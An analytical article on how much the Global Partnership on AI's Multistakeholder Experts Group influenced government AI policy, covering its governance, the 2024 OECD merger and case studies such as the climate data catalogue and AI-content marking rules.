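# The influence of GPAI's Multistakeholder Experts Group: criticism and assessment

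## What the Experts Group was and what influence means

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international initiative that brings governments and experts together to work on the responsible development and use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020. (EU texts also use "GPAI" for "general-purpose AI", which is unrelated.) Between 2020 and 2024, its reports and pilot projects came from the Multistakeholder Experts Group (the Experts Group), about 150 specialists who worked for GPAI's member governments (its Members) without pay from GPAI. People who have assessed the group disagree about how much it mattered to governments, partly because they disagree about facts and partly because "impact" can mean anything from publishing a report to changing a law.

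### From a panel to a partnership

Canada and France proposed the body in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 7 June 2018. They called for an international study group in which government experts would sit with scientists, industry and civil society, and which "must be able to work independently". By December they had a mandate and a name, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and they presented both at a G7 conference in Montréal. They modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. According to Chivot's *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"*, an article against the plan, France used the conference to win over other countries to "an IPCC of AI". Under the mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would carry out analysis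 to "guide AI policy development" and write reports at its members' request.

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), and France held it in 2019. Andrew Wyckoff, in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), dates both presidencies a year too early. He writes that every G7 country except the United States backed the panel, and that the United States came to support it in 2020, partly to shape the new body and to build a coalition that would isolate China. He says the name changed from International Panel to Global Partnership because the Trump administration wanted to avoid any association with the IPCC and climate change.

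The purpose had changed along with the name. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), issued on 15 June, committed the governments to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" through research and applied projects. How much say in policy this still left the experts was disputed for years. The founders set up four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They placed the secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation in Paris whose 2019 AI principles all Members endorsed. Two nationally funded support centres, CEIMIA in Montréal and Inria in Paris, helped the experts run their projects, and a third, NICT in Tokyo, joined later. In July 2024, after years of trouble over GPAI's money and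 mandate, the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's own AI work and that the experts would join ONE AI, the OECD's existing network of AI experts.

### How a project reached governments

Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which took effect that November, experts in the working groups proposed projects to the Steering Committee, which had six seats for government representatives and six for experts. The committee assembled the proposals into an annual work plan and sent it to the Council, the Members' decision-making body, for approval. During the work, the experts submitted drafts to both bodies for comment. The full Experts Group reviewed the results before they reached the Council.

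Ministers met in the Council once a year. Among other duties, they were to "welcome and discuss" the experts' annual report and the working groups' results, and they could issue their own recommendations based on these. Their listed duties did not include replying to the experts' recommendations or recording what governments had done about them. Finding out whether a Member used a report therefore means looking in that Member's laws, strategies and budgets.

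Under the same rules, each Member could nominate up to three experts, and anyone with relevant expertise could apply directly with a curriculum vitae and a letter explaining why they wanted to take part. The Council appointed the experts for three-year terms on the Steering Committee's recommendation. They served as individuals and did not need to be citizens of a Member country. The rules capped the group at six times the number of Members, so with 29 Members GPAI could have had up to 174 experts, of whom governments could have nominated up to 87. The governments that received the advice therefore nominated some of the experts and made the final decision on every appointment.

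Academics and other researchers dominated. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) the experts put their number at 150 and gave this breakdown:

| Background | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Science | 56% |
| Industry | 21% |
| Civil society | 8% |
| International organisations | 7% |
| Government institutions | 6% |
| Trade unions | 2% |

Two per cent of 150 experts is three people, although one of the group's four working groups covered the future of work. A third of the experts were women, and the group admitted that poorer countries had too few places. The large share of scientists also makes the group's influence harder to judge, because many of them were publishing on AI, and some were advising governments, before GPAI existed.

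### Output, uptake and influence

An output is something the experts delivered, such as a report, a tool, a dataset or a pilot project. A dated publication, or a tool that someone can open and try, is enough to prove that an output exists.

Uptake is documented use of an output by a government or another body in a law, policy, programme or standard. The evidence has to come from the body that used the output. A national strategy that cites the experts' report would count, as would a grant programme that funds something they recommended. The citation is weaker evidence than the funding, since officials may cite a report without doing anything it proposed. Praise in a speech does not count, and neither does a second report in which the experts build on their first.

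The experts' work influenced a decision if, without that work, the decision would have gone another way or come later. This is hard to establish because it requires comparison with something that never happened, and no single document can prove it. There can still be good reasons to believe it. A ministry may have changed its draft after officials read the report, or the policy may contain an unusual feature that appears in the experts' work and nowhere earlier. An official with no stake in GPAI may also say what determined the decision. Dates are most useful for ruling influence out, since a report cannot have caused a commitment that a government made before anyone had seen the text.

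Uptake can occur without influence. A civil servant who needs support for a choice already made will look for an authoritative report to cite, and the citation will look the same as one that reflects a real change of mind. Influence can also leave no written record, as when an expert talks an official out of a bad idea over lunch.

That lunch is a case of indirect influence, which works through the contacts people make, the training they receive and the vocabulary they come to share. The Experts Group worked to build this kind of influence. On 15 May 2023 it held a town hall on generative AI, where government representatives could question experts directly. Inma Martinez, who chaired the group, said the event grew out of a request from the American representatives for a quick analysis. That September, officials and experts spent two days in Montréal planning future projects in mixed teams.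 Martinez wanted the officials to come away with working methods they could use at home.

An official might hear an expert at one of these meetings draw a useful distinction between two kinds of AI risk, and a year later it might appear in her government's strategy with no footnote. She may not remember where she heard it, and she could have come across it at the OECD, in a newspaper or in a paper that the same expert wrote for a university. The absence of traces is therefore weak evidence that the meetings achieved nothing, but it also lets anyone claim indirect influence with little risk of being shown wrong. The claim is stronger when the official herself names the meeting.

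The order of events alone is weak evidence of influence. According to the GPAI report for 2023, G7 leaders called on the partnership for practical projects on generative AI "following this initiative", meaning the town hall. The G7 summit opened four days after the town hall. Governments usually negotiate summit texts over weeks, so the town hall may well not have influenced the wording, although the contacts that led up to it could have.

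### "Impact" in the group's own report

In 2022 the experts reviewed each of their projects, with a column headed "Impact". GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for that year defined impact as "what has been achieved and delivered", together with a project's contribution to GPAI's priorities and to the UN Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN member states set for 2030.

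None of the three parts of the definition requires a government to have used a project's work. Delivery refers only to output. Contribution to priorities, as the experts applied it, mostly meant that a project's subject matched one the Council had chosen. The UN goals are so broad that nearly any well-meant project fits one of them. A catalogue of AI tools for pandemics was listed under good health, and a proposal for studying social media recommendations under peace, justice and strong institutions. The word "achieved" could cover government use, and the entry on privacy-enhancing technologies does list a partnership with Singapore under the words "Government adoption", but a project could fill the whole column without any such use.

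None of this was hidden, and a young organisation has good reason to track what it delivers. The experts also knew that getting governments to use the work was a further step. Joanna Shields, who chaired the group until the end of 2022, wrote in the foreword that it was "vital that Members translate the research herein into practical action", and the group's first recommendation was that Members consider which projects they would like to adopt. The problem arises when someone later treats the column as evidence that governments had already acted. The authors were also reviewing their own work.

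### One report, followed through

The experts' report on AI and climate change is a good test case for the definitions because something happened after it. *Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021) sets out how governments could support uses of AI that cut emissions or help societies adapt, and how they could limit AI's own emissions. According to Climate Change AI's press release, also titled *Climate Change and AI* (2021), the report makes 48 recommendations and was to be presented at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The report came out in November 2021, although the experts listed it among the achievements in their annual report for 2022.

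The report is clearly an output, and it also meets every part of the 2022 definition of impact. The group had published it, climate was one of GPAI's priorities, and the experts matched the wider project to six of the UN goals. All of this would be true even if no minister had opened the report. The experts added that they had "anchored" it in institutions such as the UN Environment Programme and Brookings, a think tank in Washington. They did not explain what anchoring involved, and neither institution is a government.

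In GPAI's *Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment* (2023), the experts described several steps "to act on the recommendations", including booklets on preparing industries for AI and a joint study with the OECD on the environmental footprint of computing. The booklets are further outputs in which experts follow up experts' advice. The joint study is a little closer to uptake because the OECD put its own name to it, but it is still a study, not a policy or a standard.

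A better candidate is a data catalogue. Clutton-Brock and colleagues had recommended that governments jointly fund an international catalogue of open climate data, models and software. A year later the GPAI experts noted "significant funding from the United Kingdom" for a data catalogue for net zero, and CEIMIA's *Building a net zero data space for AI applications* traces that project back to the report. If the UK paid for the catalogue, it took up the recommendation, though with less than the joint funding the report proposed. But both accounts come from GPAI's side. The experts gave no sum and no department, and they listed the funding under next steps. In late 2023 they were still writing of "exploring the concept" with the UK. A British grant notice or budget line would confirm the funding. The Alan Turing Institute's web page *Governance and regulation for AI* lists the report among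 papers on AI and decarbonisation, but the institute is a research body, so the listing does not show that the British government acted on the report.

It is unclear whether the report influenced the British decision, if there was one. Peter Clutton-Brock, its first lead author, belonged to the Centre for AI & Climate, a British organisation that became CEIMIA's partner in building the catalogue. The report may have persuaded officials who would otherwise have spent the money elsewhere. Or the centre may have been going to propose a catalogue to them anyway, and the recommendation and the funding may both go back to the same few people. David Rolnick, another lead author, had led a long paper on climate change and machine learning in 2019, before GPAI existed, so an official could have met many of the report's ideas there. Deciding between these possibilities would take evidence from inside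 the British government, either a plan from before November 2021 or an account of why officials said yes.

The indirect effects are even harder to measure. In *A responsible AI strategy for climate action* (2021), a post that accompanied the preliminary report, the experts promised a framework for measuring "progress, benchmarks, and impacts". CEIMIA planned to count the catalogue's visits and data requests and to survey researchers about new projects that had grown out of it. This would measure the catalogue's value to researchers and start-ups, but not whether any government had changed its policy. In August 2023 the experts held an online workshop with international organisations and conservation groups, and contacts made there may have had some effect later. The following month they offered a climate track at the Montréal meeting for officials and experts, but cancelled it because too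 few participants were interested.

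## Where expert advice ended and government decisions began

The experts' climate report gave governments 48 recommendations, but some governments did not think GPAI should recommend policy. Andrew Wyckoff described the disagreement in a September 2024 Brookings article. He wrote that the experts who joined GPAI expected to recommend AI policy and take part in international policymaking, while the United States and some large European governments thought from the start that policy and norms were a job for officials with formal mandates, who met at places like the OECD and the European Commission. These governments wanted GPAI to supply practical tools for carrying out policy.

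Wyckoff thought this confusion about the mission was perhaps GPAI's most basic problem, ahead of its structure and budget. He argued that it frustrated the experts and left the group with too few useful results. He concluded that anyone setting up a new international body should give it a precise mandate with clear milestones and explain it to everyone involved.

Wyckoff was well placed to know what governments wanted, but he also had an interest in the matter. He directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation for more than a decade, according to his Brookings profile page, *Andrew Wyckoff*. During that time, his directorate hosted GPAI and produced the OECD's AI principles. He had left the post by the time he wrote the article. Under the governments' reading, policy work stayed at the OECD, and Wyckoff welcomed the merger that brought GPAI's work there as well. He quoted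 none of the frustrated experts and did not say which European governments he meant.

### What GPAI's own texts allowed

The first plans supported the experts' reading. The 2018 mandate gave the panel a role in guiding policy. The French government's undated draft, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, went further by having participating countries "commit to consider and advance" the panel's observations and conclusions. A government that ignored a report would have broken that commitment, though it would not have been obliged to follow the advice.

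The shift to applied projects by the launch fits the governments' reading, but some participants still expected to give advice. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society organisation with a place in the working group on responsible AI, announced on launch day that GPAI's experts would evaluate new AI technology and advise member states. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) supports both sides. The experts were to develop "annual reports and recommendations", but GPAI also explained that it had placed its secretariat at the OECD to connect its own "scientific and technical work" with the OECD's "international AI policy leadership".

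The terms of reference that ministers approved in Tokyo in November 2022 come closest to settling the question. Under them, GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI and the OECD principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Projects could still help inform Members' policymaking, and experts could make "practical recommendations" about how to use AI in line with the principles. Wyckoff's description of the governments' position was therefore accurate for 2022. It is less certain that they had held this position "from the outset", because the 2022 terms were a revision and France, one of the two founders, had begun with larger ambitions.

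The experts went beyond tools and also advised Members on regulation. The data governance group's mandate, as quoted in a framework paper (GPAI 2025), was to "collate evidence, shape research, undertake applied AI projects and provide expertise". In the experts' annual report for 2022, this group asked Members to consider how data protection laws and economic regulation could cover a broader idea of data rights. The innovation group asked them to consider either a formal framework for regulating AI or guidelines for industry. Joanna Shields, the outgoing chair, wrote in the foreword that GPAI had a role in setting "the standards for using this rapidly-developing technology", which is almost exactly the role that ministers ruled out in Tokyo.

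Still, the experts did not claim the right to decide. In the same report, they welcomed President Macron's statement at the 2021 summit that heads of state and government were counting on them but that it would be "up to us to decide on collective rules". Both sides accepted that governments made the rules, but they disagreed over whether the experts should propose what those rules might contain. The phrase "practical recommendations" was vague enough for both sides to think they were right.

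### Governments chose the questions and experts wrote the answers

Governments had the most control at the beginning of a project. The country next in line to chair the Council proposed the themes for the following year, taking the experts' suggestions into account, and ministers approved them. Governments had less control in the Steering Committee, where a decision needed a two-thirds majority if anyone objected. With all the seats filled and everyone voting, the six government representatives needed the support of at least two experts to pass a work plan, although the Council had the final say.

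Once the Council had approved a project, the experts took control of it. At least three of them led each project, all the leaders had to approve the text, and the experts in the working group were solely responsible for it. Governments could comment on drafts but had no vote on the final wording. However, if an organisation offered a project money or other significant support, a single Member could stop the collaboration by objecting.

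GPAI published expert reports under its own name, with disclaimers that they might not represent its views. In its first year, the *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) attributed its contents to the "personal opinions" of the experts, which were not necessarily the views of their employers, GPAI, the OECD or the members of either body. The 2022 terms made disclaimers compulsory on all GPAI outputs. After the merger, the OECD put a firmer notice above the archived expert reports on the web page of its *Working Group on Data Governance*, stating that Members had not approved the reports and that they should not be considered to reflect Members' positions.

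Such disclaimers helped protect the experts' independence, which observers had feared for even before GPAI existed. In August 2019, the *Nature* article *International AI ethics panel must be independent* called for shielding the planned body from undue influence. An official from Israel's justice ministry and a researcher from IBM sat in the responsible AI group, and the disclaimer let them put their names to a text without committing their employers. Governments also had less reason to dispute wording that nobody would take for their own position. They still influenced the work through their choice of themes and their power to appoint experts.

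The arrangement was probably also faster. The responsible AI group had a report ready for the Montréal summit in November 2020, five months after GPAI's launch. The fifteen founding members would have had trouble negotiating a common text that quickly, especially during a pandemic.

The disclaimer meant that no government had to respond to the experts' recommendations or stand behind them. It also made the reports less useful to sympathetic officials. An official trying to persuade a finance ministry to fund a recommended programme could say that respected experts supported it, but not that her own government had endorsed it.

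### What the two chairs asked for

In her last foreword, Shields, who worked at the British company BenevolentAI, asked governments for a closer relationship. She wrote that GPAI needed to "better empower" its experts, "trust them, listen to them", and let their knowledge guide it. The experts as a whole made stronger ties with Members their main priority for 2023, and they wanted governments involved in projects from conception to implementation. They had some reason to ask, since GPAI expected each of them to volunteer six to eight hours a month and to cover their own travel unless their country or employer helped.

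Shields's plea fits Wyckoff's account of frustrated experts, but it does not confirm his explanation. She did not mention a dispute over the mandate, and a group can feel neglected even when everyone agrees about its job. Her politeness does not show that relations were good, because she was writing in an official report to the governments whose support she wanted.

Inma Martinez, who succeeded her, was a technology adviser whom a Member had nominated as an expert. After the American request for an analysis of generative AI, she called together the support centres and the working groups' co-chairs in January 2023 and proposed the town hall. In her letter introducing the 2023 report, she wrote that the group could react because she had been able to deal directly with one of the Members. She also asked for a protocol that would let experts bring new developments to Members' attention "with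 ease". Both remarks suggest that the formal route through the committees worked poorly for urgent matters.

The officials' questions at the town hall and afterwards went well beyond tools to what the law should be. According to GPAI, Members asked about risks that existing regulation did not cover and about defining liability for AI systems. The discussion also covered whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, needed broader requirements. The United States, which Wyckoff lists among the governments that wanted GPAI to stay out of policymaking, had prompted the meeting. It had asked for analysis rather than a recommendation, so the request does not contradict him. But it does suggest that officials were more willing to hear experts on regulation when governments had chosen the subject and nobody would publish the answer as GPAI policy.

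CEIMIA had proposed an innovation workshop in earlier years without success. Martinez wrote that it took place that September because the experts and the support centres "fought hard for it". Eighty people from 18 countries attended, and they proposed 44 initiatives, starting from the results of a survey of Members' priorities. Participants rated the event nine out of ten on average, but their satisfaction is poor evidence that their governments would do anything differently.

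The experts' plans for 2024 included five future projects from the workshop, among them one on coordinating access to computing power and another on auditing whether AI developers followed safety codes. The experts had involved officials in the planning, but all five projects still needed a Member government to volunteer to adopt them.

The cancelled climate track looks worse, because climate change was one of four priorities that Members themselves had set for the group. Governments may have named priorities that they were unwilling to spend two days on. But experts could have joined the track too, and GPAI did not report who had signed up for each track. Both remaining tracks were also about generative AI, which dominated discussion of AI that year. Climate came back as one of the five future projects.

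### Approval after the merger

The merger plan gave experts a clearer role in policy and governments more power over what appeared under GPAI's name. GPAI's secretariat wrote the plan, a concept note, at Members' request. Government representatives approved it on 26 June 2024 and then sent it to ministers for final approval. GPAI (2024) dropped the 2022 restriction on policy and proposed an expert community that would provide "policy, research and technical advice".

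The note also removed the experts' votes. Member countries would decide by consensus in the new Plenary, which would approve the work programme and the documents. The co-chairs of the expert working groups would attend as observers, along with the support centres and representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community. Observers could speak but not take part in decisions. Experts would also sit on a Steering Group that prepared the Plenary's business but, unlike the old Steering Committee, made no decisions. Individuals could no longer apply to become experts. Member countries would nominate them instead, and the secretariat could invite others to fill gaps.

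A report would now take a different path:

1. The secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts.
2. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
3. The secretariat writes the full document in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary approves the document and clears it for release, and it appears with the GPAI and OECD logos.

Experts who wanted to work outside the official programme could use an affiliated brand, with a logo and colours that set their work apart from approved documents. They would first have to send members a proposal through the secretariat, and members would have three weeks to comment on it and on the use of the brand. The draft rules did not cover what would happen if a member objected. The partnership's budget would not pay for these projects.

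Supporters of these rules can argue that governments are more likely to use advice they helped shape. An official who commented on the outline and approved the final text knows what is in it, and her government would find it awkward to dismiss the report later. The experts also hear objections while they can still address them. Wyckoff expected the new structure to give GPAI's work a "direct channel" into OECD policy recommendations and soft law, meaning standards that governments adopt without being legally bound by them.

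The same rules let governments filter the advice. Under consensus, one reluctant member can hold up a document until the others agree to weaken it. In their 2023 report, for example, the experts warned that AI systems for policing crime could also be used against peaceful protesters. A government that used such systems might well ask them to soften or remove the warning. Experts who expected that request might leave the warning out of the first draft, and outsiders would not know it was missing. The affiliated brand offers a way around this, but without the partnership's money or its members' endorsement.

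Wyckoff acknowledged this risk when he praised small groups like the G7 for avoiding "gridlock or diluted recommendations", but he thought the merged body would be small enough to avoid it too. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the body now has 46 member countries and the European Union, which makes it hard to reach consensus on a sentence about police surveillance. The two arguments are compatible, since governments may well make more use of reports that say less. Comparing the experts' drafts with the versions that the Plenary approved would show how much was lost.

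The IPCC, on which Canada and France had modelled their original panel, deals with the problem by dividing its reports. Scientists write the long chapters, and governments accept these without negotiating the wording. Governments then go through a short summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on all of it, while scientists check that each statement still matches the chapters. A government can get a sentence in the summary toned down, but the evidence stays in the published chapters. In an article calling for a similar panel on AI, the United Nations University credited the IPCC with laying the foundation for policies that led to the Paris Agreement.

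The Experts Group's members wrote its reports, and governments could not alter them, but the group had no summary that governments had agreed to. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat writes any document that carries the GPAI name, and governments approve all of it.

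## Whether governments used the group's work

Governments did not have to approve or use the experts' reports. In his Brookings article, Wyckoff wrote that the dispute over GPAI's mission had led to "a dearth of useful outputs, reducing its visibility". He did not name any project he thought useless, but compared GPAI's work with a list of products from the OECD, where he had been a director. He thought GPAI's most demonstrable success was diplomatic, as its membership had nearly doubled from 15 to 29.

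GPAI counted 18 of the experts' projects as "delivered" in 2023, and CEIMIA's *Activity Report* gives a total of 50 deliverables from 28 projects up to March 2024. Both counts are too high, since thirteen of the 2023 projects reappeared as "continuing" in the plan for 2024 and CEIMIA's total includes work it did outside GPAI. Even so, the volunteers produced dozens of reports and tools. If Wyckoff was right, it must be because governments did little with this work.

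### The experts' appeals to governments

In their annual report for 2022, the GPAI experts made 12 recommendations to Members. In ten of them, they asked governments only to "consider" something, such as investing in institutions that share data or supporting training in AI. A government could accept these ten without doing anything, and nobody could check whether it had considered them. In the other two, the experts called for prize contests for responsible AI, with budgets ranging from 250,000 (in an unnamed currency) into the millions, and for tools to measure how AI projects affect the UN's development goals.

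To build closer ties, the experts proposed that each Member start by adopting a project from the 2023 plan. A Member could join the project's steering group or help to roll out the results. The experts gave four examples of projects on which they were already working with Members. The only national governments they named in these examples were the United Kingdom and Singapore, though GPAI had 25 Members at the time. A year later the experts repeated the appeal, offering all 12 new projects for 2024 for "immediate adoption" because the projects needed more money than Canada and France were providing.

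The experts would have had less reason to appeal twice if many governments had been using their work, but the appeals do not prove that none did. The individual cases are better evidence, because the appeals sought partners for future projects, and governments may have used earlier reports without telling the experts. "Should consider" is also normal wording for advisers who cannot give orders, and no government could have acted on recommendations the experts had only just published.

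### Marking AI-generated content

The case with the largest potential effect involves an EU-wide law. In 2023 Alistair Knott, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and 11 co-authors proposed a rule for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Before releasing a model to the public, its developer would have to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting the model's output and make that tool public. At least eight of the 12 authors belonged to the Experts Group in 2022 or 2023.

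Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, providers must mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated, as far as technically feasible. Like the experts' proposal, the article puts the duty on the company behind the system and not only on the person who posts the picture, but it does not make a public detection tool a condition of release. The EU took longer to settle how companies should comply. In July 2026, Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* described a new EU code of practice as the "first concrete articulation" of the duty.

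The dates are consistent with influence. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required people who used deepfakes to disclose them, but it placed no general duty on providers to mark content. Negotiators added that duty later and reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, after the experts had made their proposal. But the negotiators could have taken the idea from elsewhere. China had required providers to mark synthetic content since January 2023, and that July seven American companies promised the White House that they would develop systems such as watermarking. An amendment that cited Knott and his co-authors, or a negotiator who credited them, would be much better evidence of influence than the resemblance between the two texts.

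Researchers have cited the proposal, for example in *When AI Eats Itself* (2024), a paper on the effects of training AI on AI-generated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments back, also cites it. That citation does not show that any government acted on the proposal, because the report is a review of research and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote the proposal with 11 others.

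### "Executive Orders and AI directives"

In her letter introducing GPAI's 2023 report, Inma Martinez wrote that some of the experts' solutions had been presented to the US Congress and the European Commission and "been incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives". She did not name an order, a directive or a project.

The order in question is probably the one on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, shortly before the report came out. It required the Commerce Department to study methods of labelling and detecting synthetic content, a subject close to what Knott and his co-authors had written about. Two of those co-authors, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had testified to a US Senate subcommittee that July, so American officials could have heard the idea from them. But both men were among the best-known AI researchers in the world and did not need GPAI to get officials' attention.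 The companies' promises to the White House, made three months before the order, also covered watermarking.

The "AI directives" are harder to find. The AI Act is a regulation, and the EU was still negotiating it when Martinez wrote. The Commission had proposed a directive on liability for AI in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but the EU never adopted it. Martinez may have been using "directives" loosely to mean guidance or draft rules. Unless someone identifies the text and the passage that came from GPAI, her statement is only a chair's claim about her own group's success.

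### Social media studies and the Christchurch Call

From GPAI's first year, some of its experts wanted to know whether recommender systems, which choose what social media users see, push people towards harmful content. They proposed that companies study this themselves and publish the findings without exposing users' data or trade secrets. They took the idea to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, and to the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments against terrorist content online that New Zealand and France launched in 2019 after the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch. In 2022 the experts reported that they had "successfully pushed for the implementation of pilot projects" in such forums.

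One programme fits this description. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced an initiative under the Call to develop privacy-protecting software for studying the effects of algorithms. This is probably the "new initiative" that the GPAI experts planned to support. Companies that joined the Call in 2019 had already committed to reviewing algorithms that might lead users to extremist content, so the experts did not introduce the subject, though they may have influenced how the Call's supporters pursued it. Knott, who helped lead the GPAI project, worked in Wellington and might have reached the New Zealand officials without GPAI.

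It is also unclear how much the experts got. In the report announcing their success, they planned to keep "advocating for" studies with the companies, and their plan for 2023 included carrying out one such study. At that point, they seem to have gained a hearing but not yet the study they wanted.

### Money from Singapore and Britain

Privacy-enhancing technologies let people analyse data without seeing all of the underlying records. The experts chose to demonstrate them in two areas, pandemics and urban transport, and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, joined as a partner. CEIMIA put Singapore's contribution at $1.5 million. In its *2023 GPAI summit project retrospective*, the centre said that it, IMDA and a third partner, NTU, were ready to support further pilots.

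However, Singapore was helping to produce an output and was not yet using one. By March 2024 the partners had delivered what CEIMIA called an "introductory technical demonstration". GPAI's 2024 work plan had no separate project on these technologies.

Singapore also had its own reasons to be interested. IMDA had opened a testing programme for privacy-enhancing technologies in July 2022, and one of its officials, Yeong Zee Kin, was a member of GPAI's data governance group that year. The experts may have persuaded IMDA to do more, or IMDA may have used GPAI to find foreign partners for work it already wanted to do, in which case the government influenced the experts.

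Britain paid for research and guidance on data trusts, which manage data on other people's behalf, and data justice, which concerns how fairly data represents and benefits different groups. CEIMIA reported $3.3 million for these projects. The funding shows that Britain valued the subjects enough to pay for work on them, but not that it changed its own rules in response.

The other British contribution, which CEIMIA put at $2.1 million over three years, was for the net zero data catalogue that followed the experts' climate report. In their 2022 report, the GPAI experts named the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy as a collaborator and wrote that the project was implementing the climate report's first recommendation. This is the best-documented case of uptake, though these details all come from GPAI's side.

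France, Germany, Poland and Singapore field-tested a web portal that helps small businesses find suppliers of AI. AI Singapore, a national programme, gave technical support, and its director co-chaired the working group behind the portal. The experts wrote in the same report that Members still needed to deploy the portal.

### Transparency about public algorithms

Some of the group's work was published too late to have influenced the policies it resembles. In December 2024, GPAI experts published recommendations on how governments should disclose the algorithms they use. They compared the strengths and weaknesses of different methods, including publishing information without waiting for a request. According to the OECD's web page *Responsible AI Working Group*, the recommendations come with decision trees and benchmarks to help officials choose.

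By then, Amsterdam and Helsinki had already opened public registers of their algorithms, in 2020, and the British government had published a standard for recording such information, in 2021. The experts could learn from these schemes, but their advice came too late to have inspired them. It may be more useful to governments that start later. If one of those governments cited the decision trees in its own rules, that would be a clear case of uptake. The OECD's description of the project does not mention any government that has used the decision trees.

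### The G7's request for projects

In the communiqué they issued in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023, G7 leaders started talks on generative AI, known as the Hiroshima AI Process, and encouraged GPAI to carry out practical projects. This counts against Wyckoff's point about low visibility. But Japan chaired both the G7 and GPAI's Council at the time, so it had an obvious reason to include the partnership.

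The leaders were asking for future work, so their request does not show that anyone had used the earlier reports. Many of the projects the experts offered in reply were already under way. Martinez wrote that the GPAI co-chairs had compared the G7's concerns with their portfolio and found that the group was already working on some of them. She counted 18 "solutions" in development.

In October 2023 the G7 published principles and a code of conduct for AI developers. The code included watermarking, but the American companies had already promised that, so its inclusion is weak evidence of GPAI's influence. The more visible result was new capacity for GPAI itself. In December 2023, according to CEIMIA, Members appointed the Tokyo support centre to help with work on generative AI. The experts also proposed a project on generative AI safety that would span all four working groups. Governments had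 responded to the excitement over ChatGPT by giving the experts more to do, but whether they also took the experts' advice would only become clear from later decisions.

### Why governments may have used so little

In his Brookings article, Wyckoff attributed part of the problem to the centres in Montréal and Paris organising everything of substance, which he said left other Members with little sense of ownership and other organisations without a clear way to contribute. CEIMIA's goals and projects give this some support. One of its five strategic objectives was to showcase AI from Quebec and the rest of Canada, and Canadian experts or organisations were actively involved in 56 per cent of its projects. Officials in other member countries could reasonably have felt little ownership of such projects.

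Members had to approve the work plan, and their officials attended events when invited. At the 2023 innovation workshop, CEIMIA counted 59 government delegates from 18 countries, along with 19 GPAI experts. This suggests that more governments were interested in the work than the few that paid for projects.

Funding was another difficulty. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Wyckoff wrote that governments found it "nearly impossible" to give money to another government's centre, and that the unstable budget led to frequent staff turnover and lost momentum, though he gave no turnover figures. The British and Singaporean contributions show that governments could fund projects supported by CEIMIA, a non-profit organisation. But CEIMIA's seed money was small, at a little over C$3.5 million for 28 projects, or about C$125,000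 each. By comparison, Wyckoff thought a new international body needed at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

A small budget can explain why so many projects ended in a report or a prototype. It is a weaker explanation for why a ministry would leave a finished report unread, since reading it costs almost nothing. Staff turnover may matter more. Someone has to know which official is drafting a strategy, send that official the relevant pages and follow up, and a new employee has to build those contacts from scratch.

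The experts also tended to look for government users after writing their advice. They published recommendations on using AI to discover drugs in 2021, but in late 2022 they still listed talking to Members' public health officials as a next step. On data justice, the experts and their partners produced guides, a literature review, a video and 12 reports from pilot partners before planning a campaign to discuss with Members how to carry out the recommendations. CEIMIA promoted the project with 76 posts on LinkedIn and X, which received about 24,000 impressions in total.

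Data justice touches on privacy, trade, welfare and the rights of Indigenous peoples, so no single ministry was likely to see it as its own business. IMDA took an interest in the privacy-technology project and a British department in the climate catalogue, and both projects attracted money. Experts still have reason to do work that no government has ordered. A government is unlikely to commission a study of how its own data collection harms the people whose data it collects, and an independent group is useful partly because it can do such a study anyway.

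Supporters can argue that the group needed more time. Joanna Shields wrote in her last foreword that GPAI had been "finding its feet in the grips of the global pandemic". The 2020 summit was online and the 2021 summit partly so, which made it hard for experts to get to know officials. Laws also take years to pass. The EU took more than three years to turn the Commission's draft of the AI Act into the final text, nearly as long as the Experts Group existed.

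This answer was good in 2022 but weaker by September 2024, when Wyckoff wrote. The pandemic had also given the group a chance to be useful quickly. Its experts assessed AI tools for fighting Covid-19 and planned a common system for pandemic modelling. The report on a working prototype, listed on the OECD's *Responsible AI Working Group* page, came out in December 2024. That was 19 months after the World Health Organization ended the global emergency, though the work may help in a future pandemic.

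### Has anyone measured it?

At a summit in India in February 2026, after the merger, ministers and heads of delegation credited the integrated partnership with building "important bridges between research and AI policy development", according to GPAI (2026). They gave no example of a policy that the Experts Group had changed.

There is no known independent evaluation of the group's effect on policy. CEIMIA assesses its own performance and lists "adoption of outputs" first among its measures of impact. In a report to its board and partners, it said it had met or exceeded its targets and described 34 of the 50 deliverables as "real-world, applied". However, these are CEIMIA's judgments of its own work, and a tool can be applied without a government using it.

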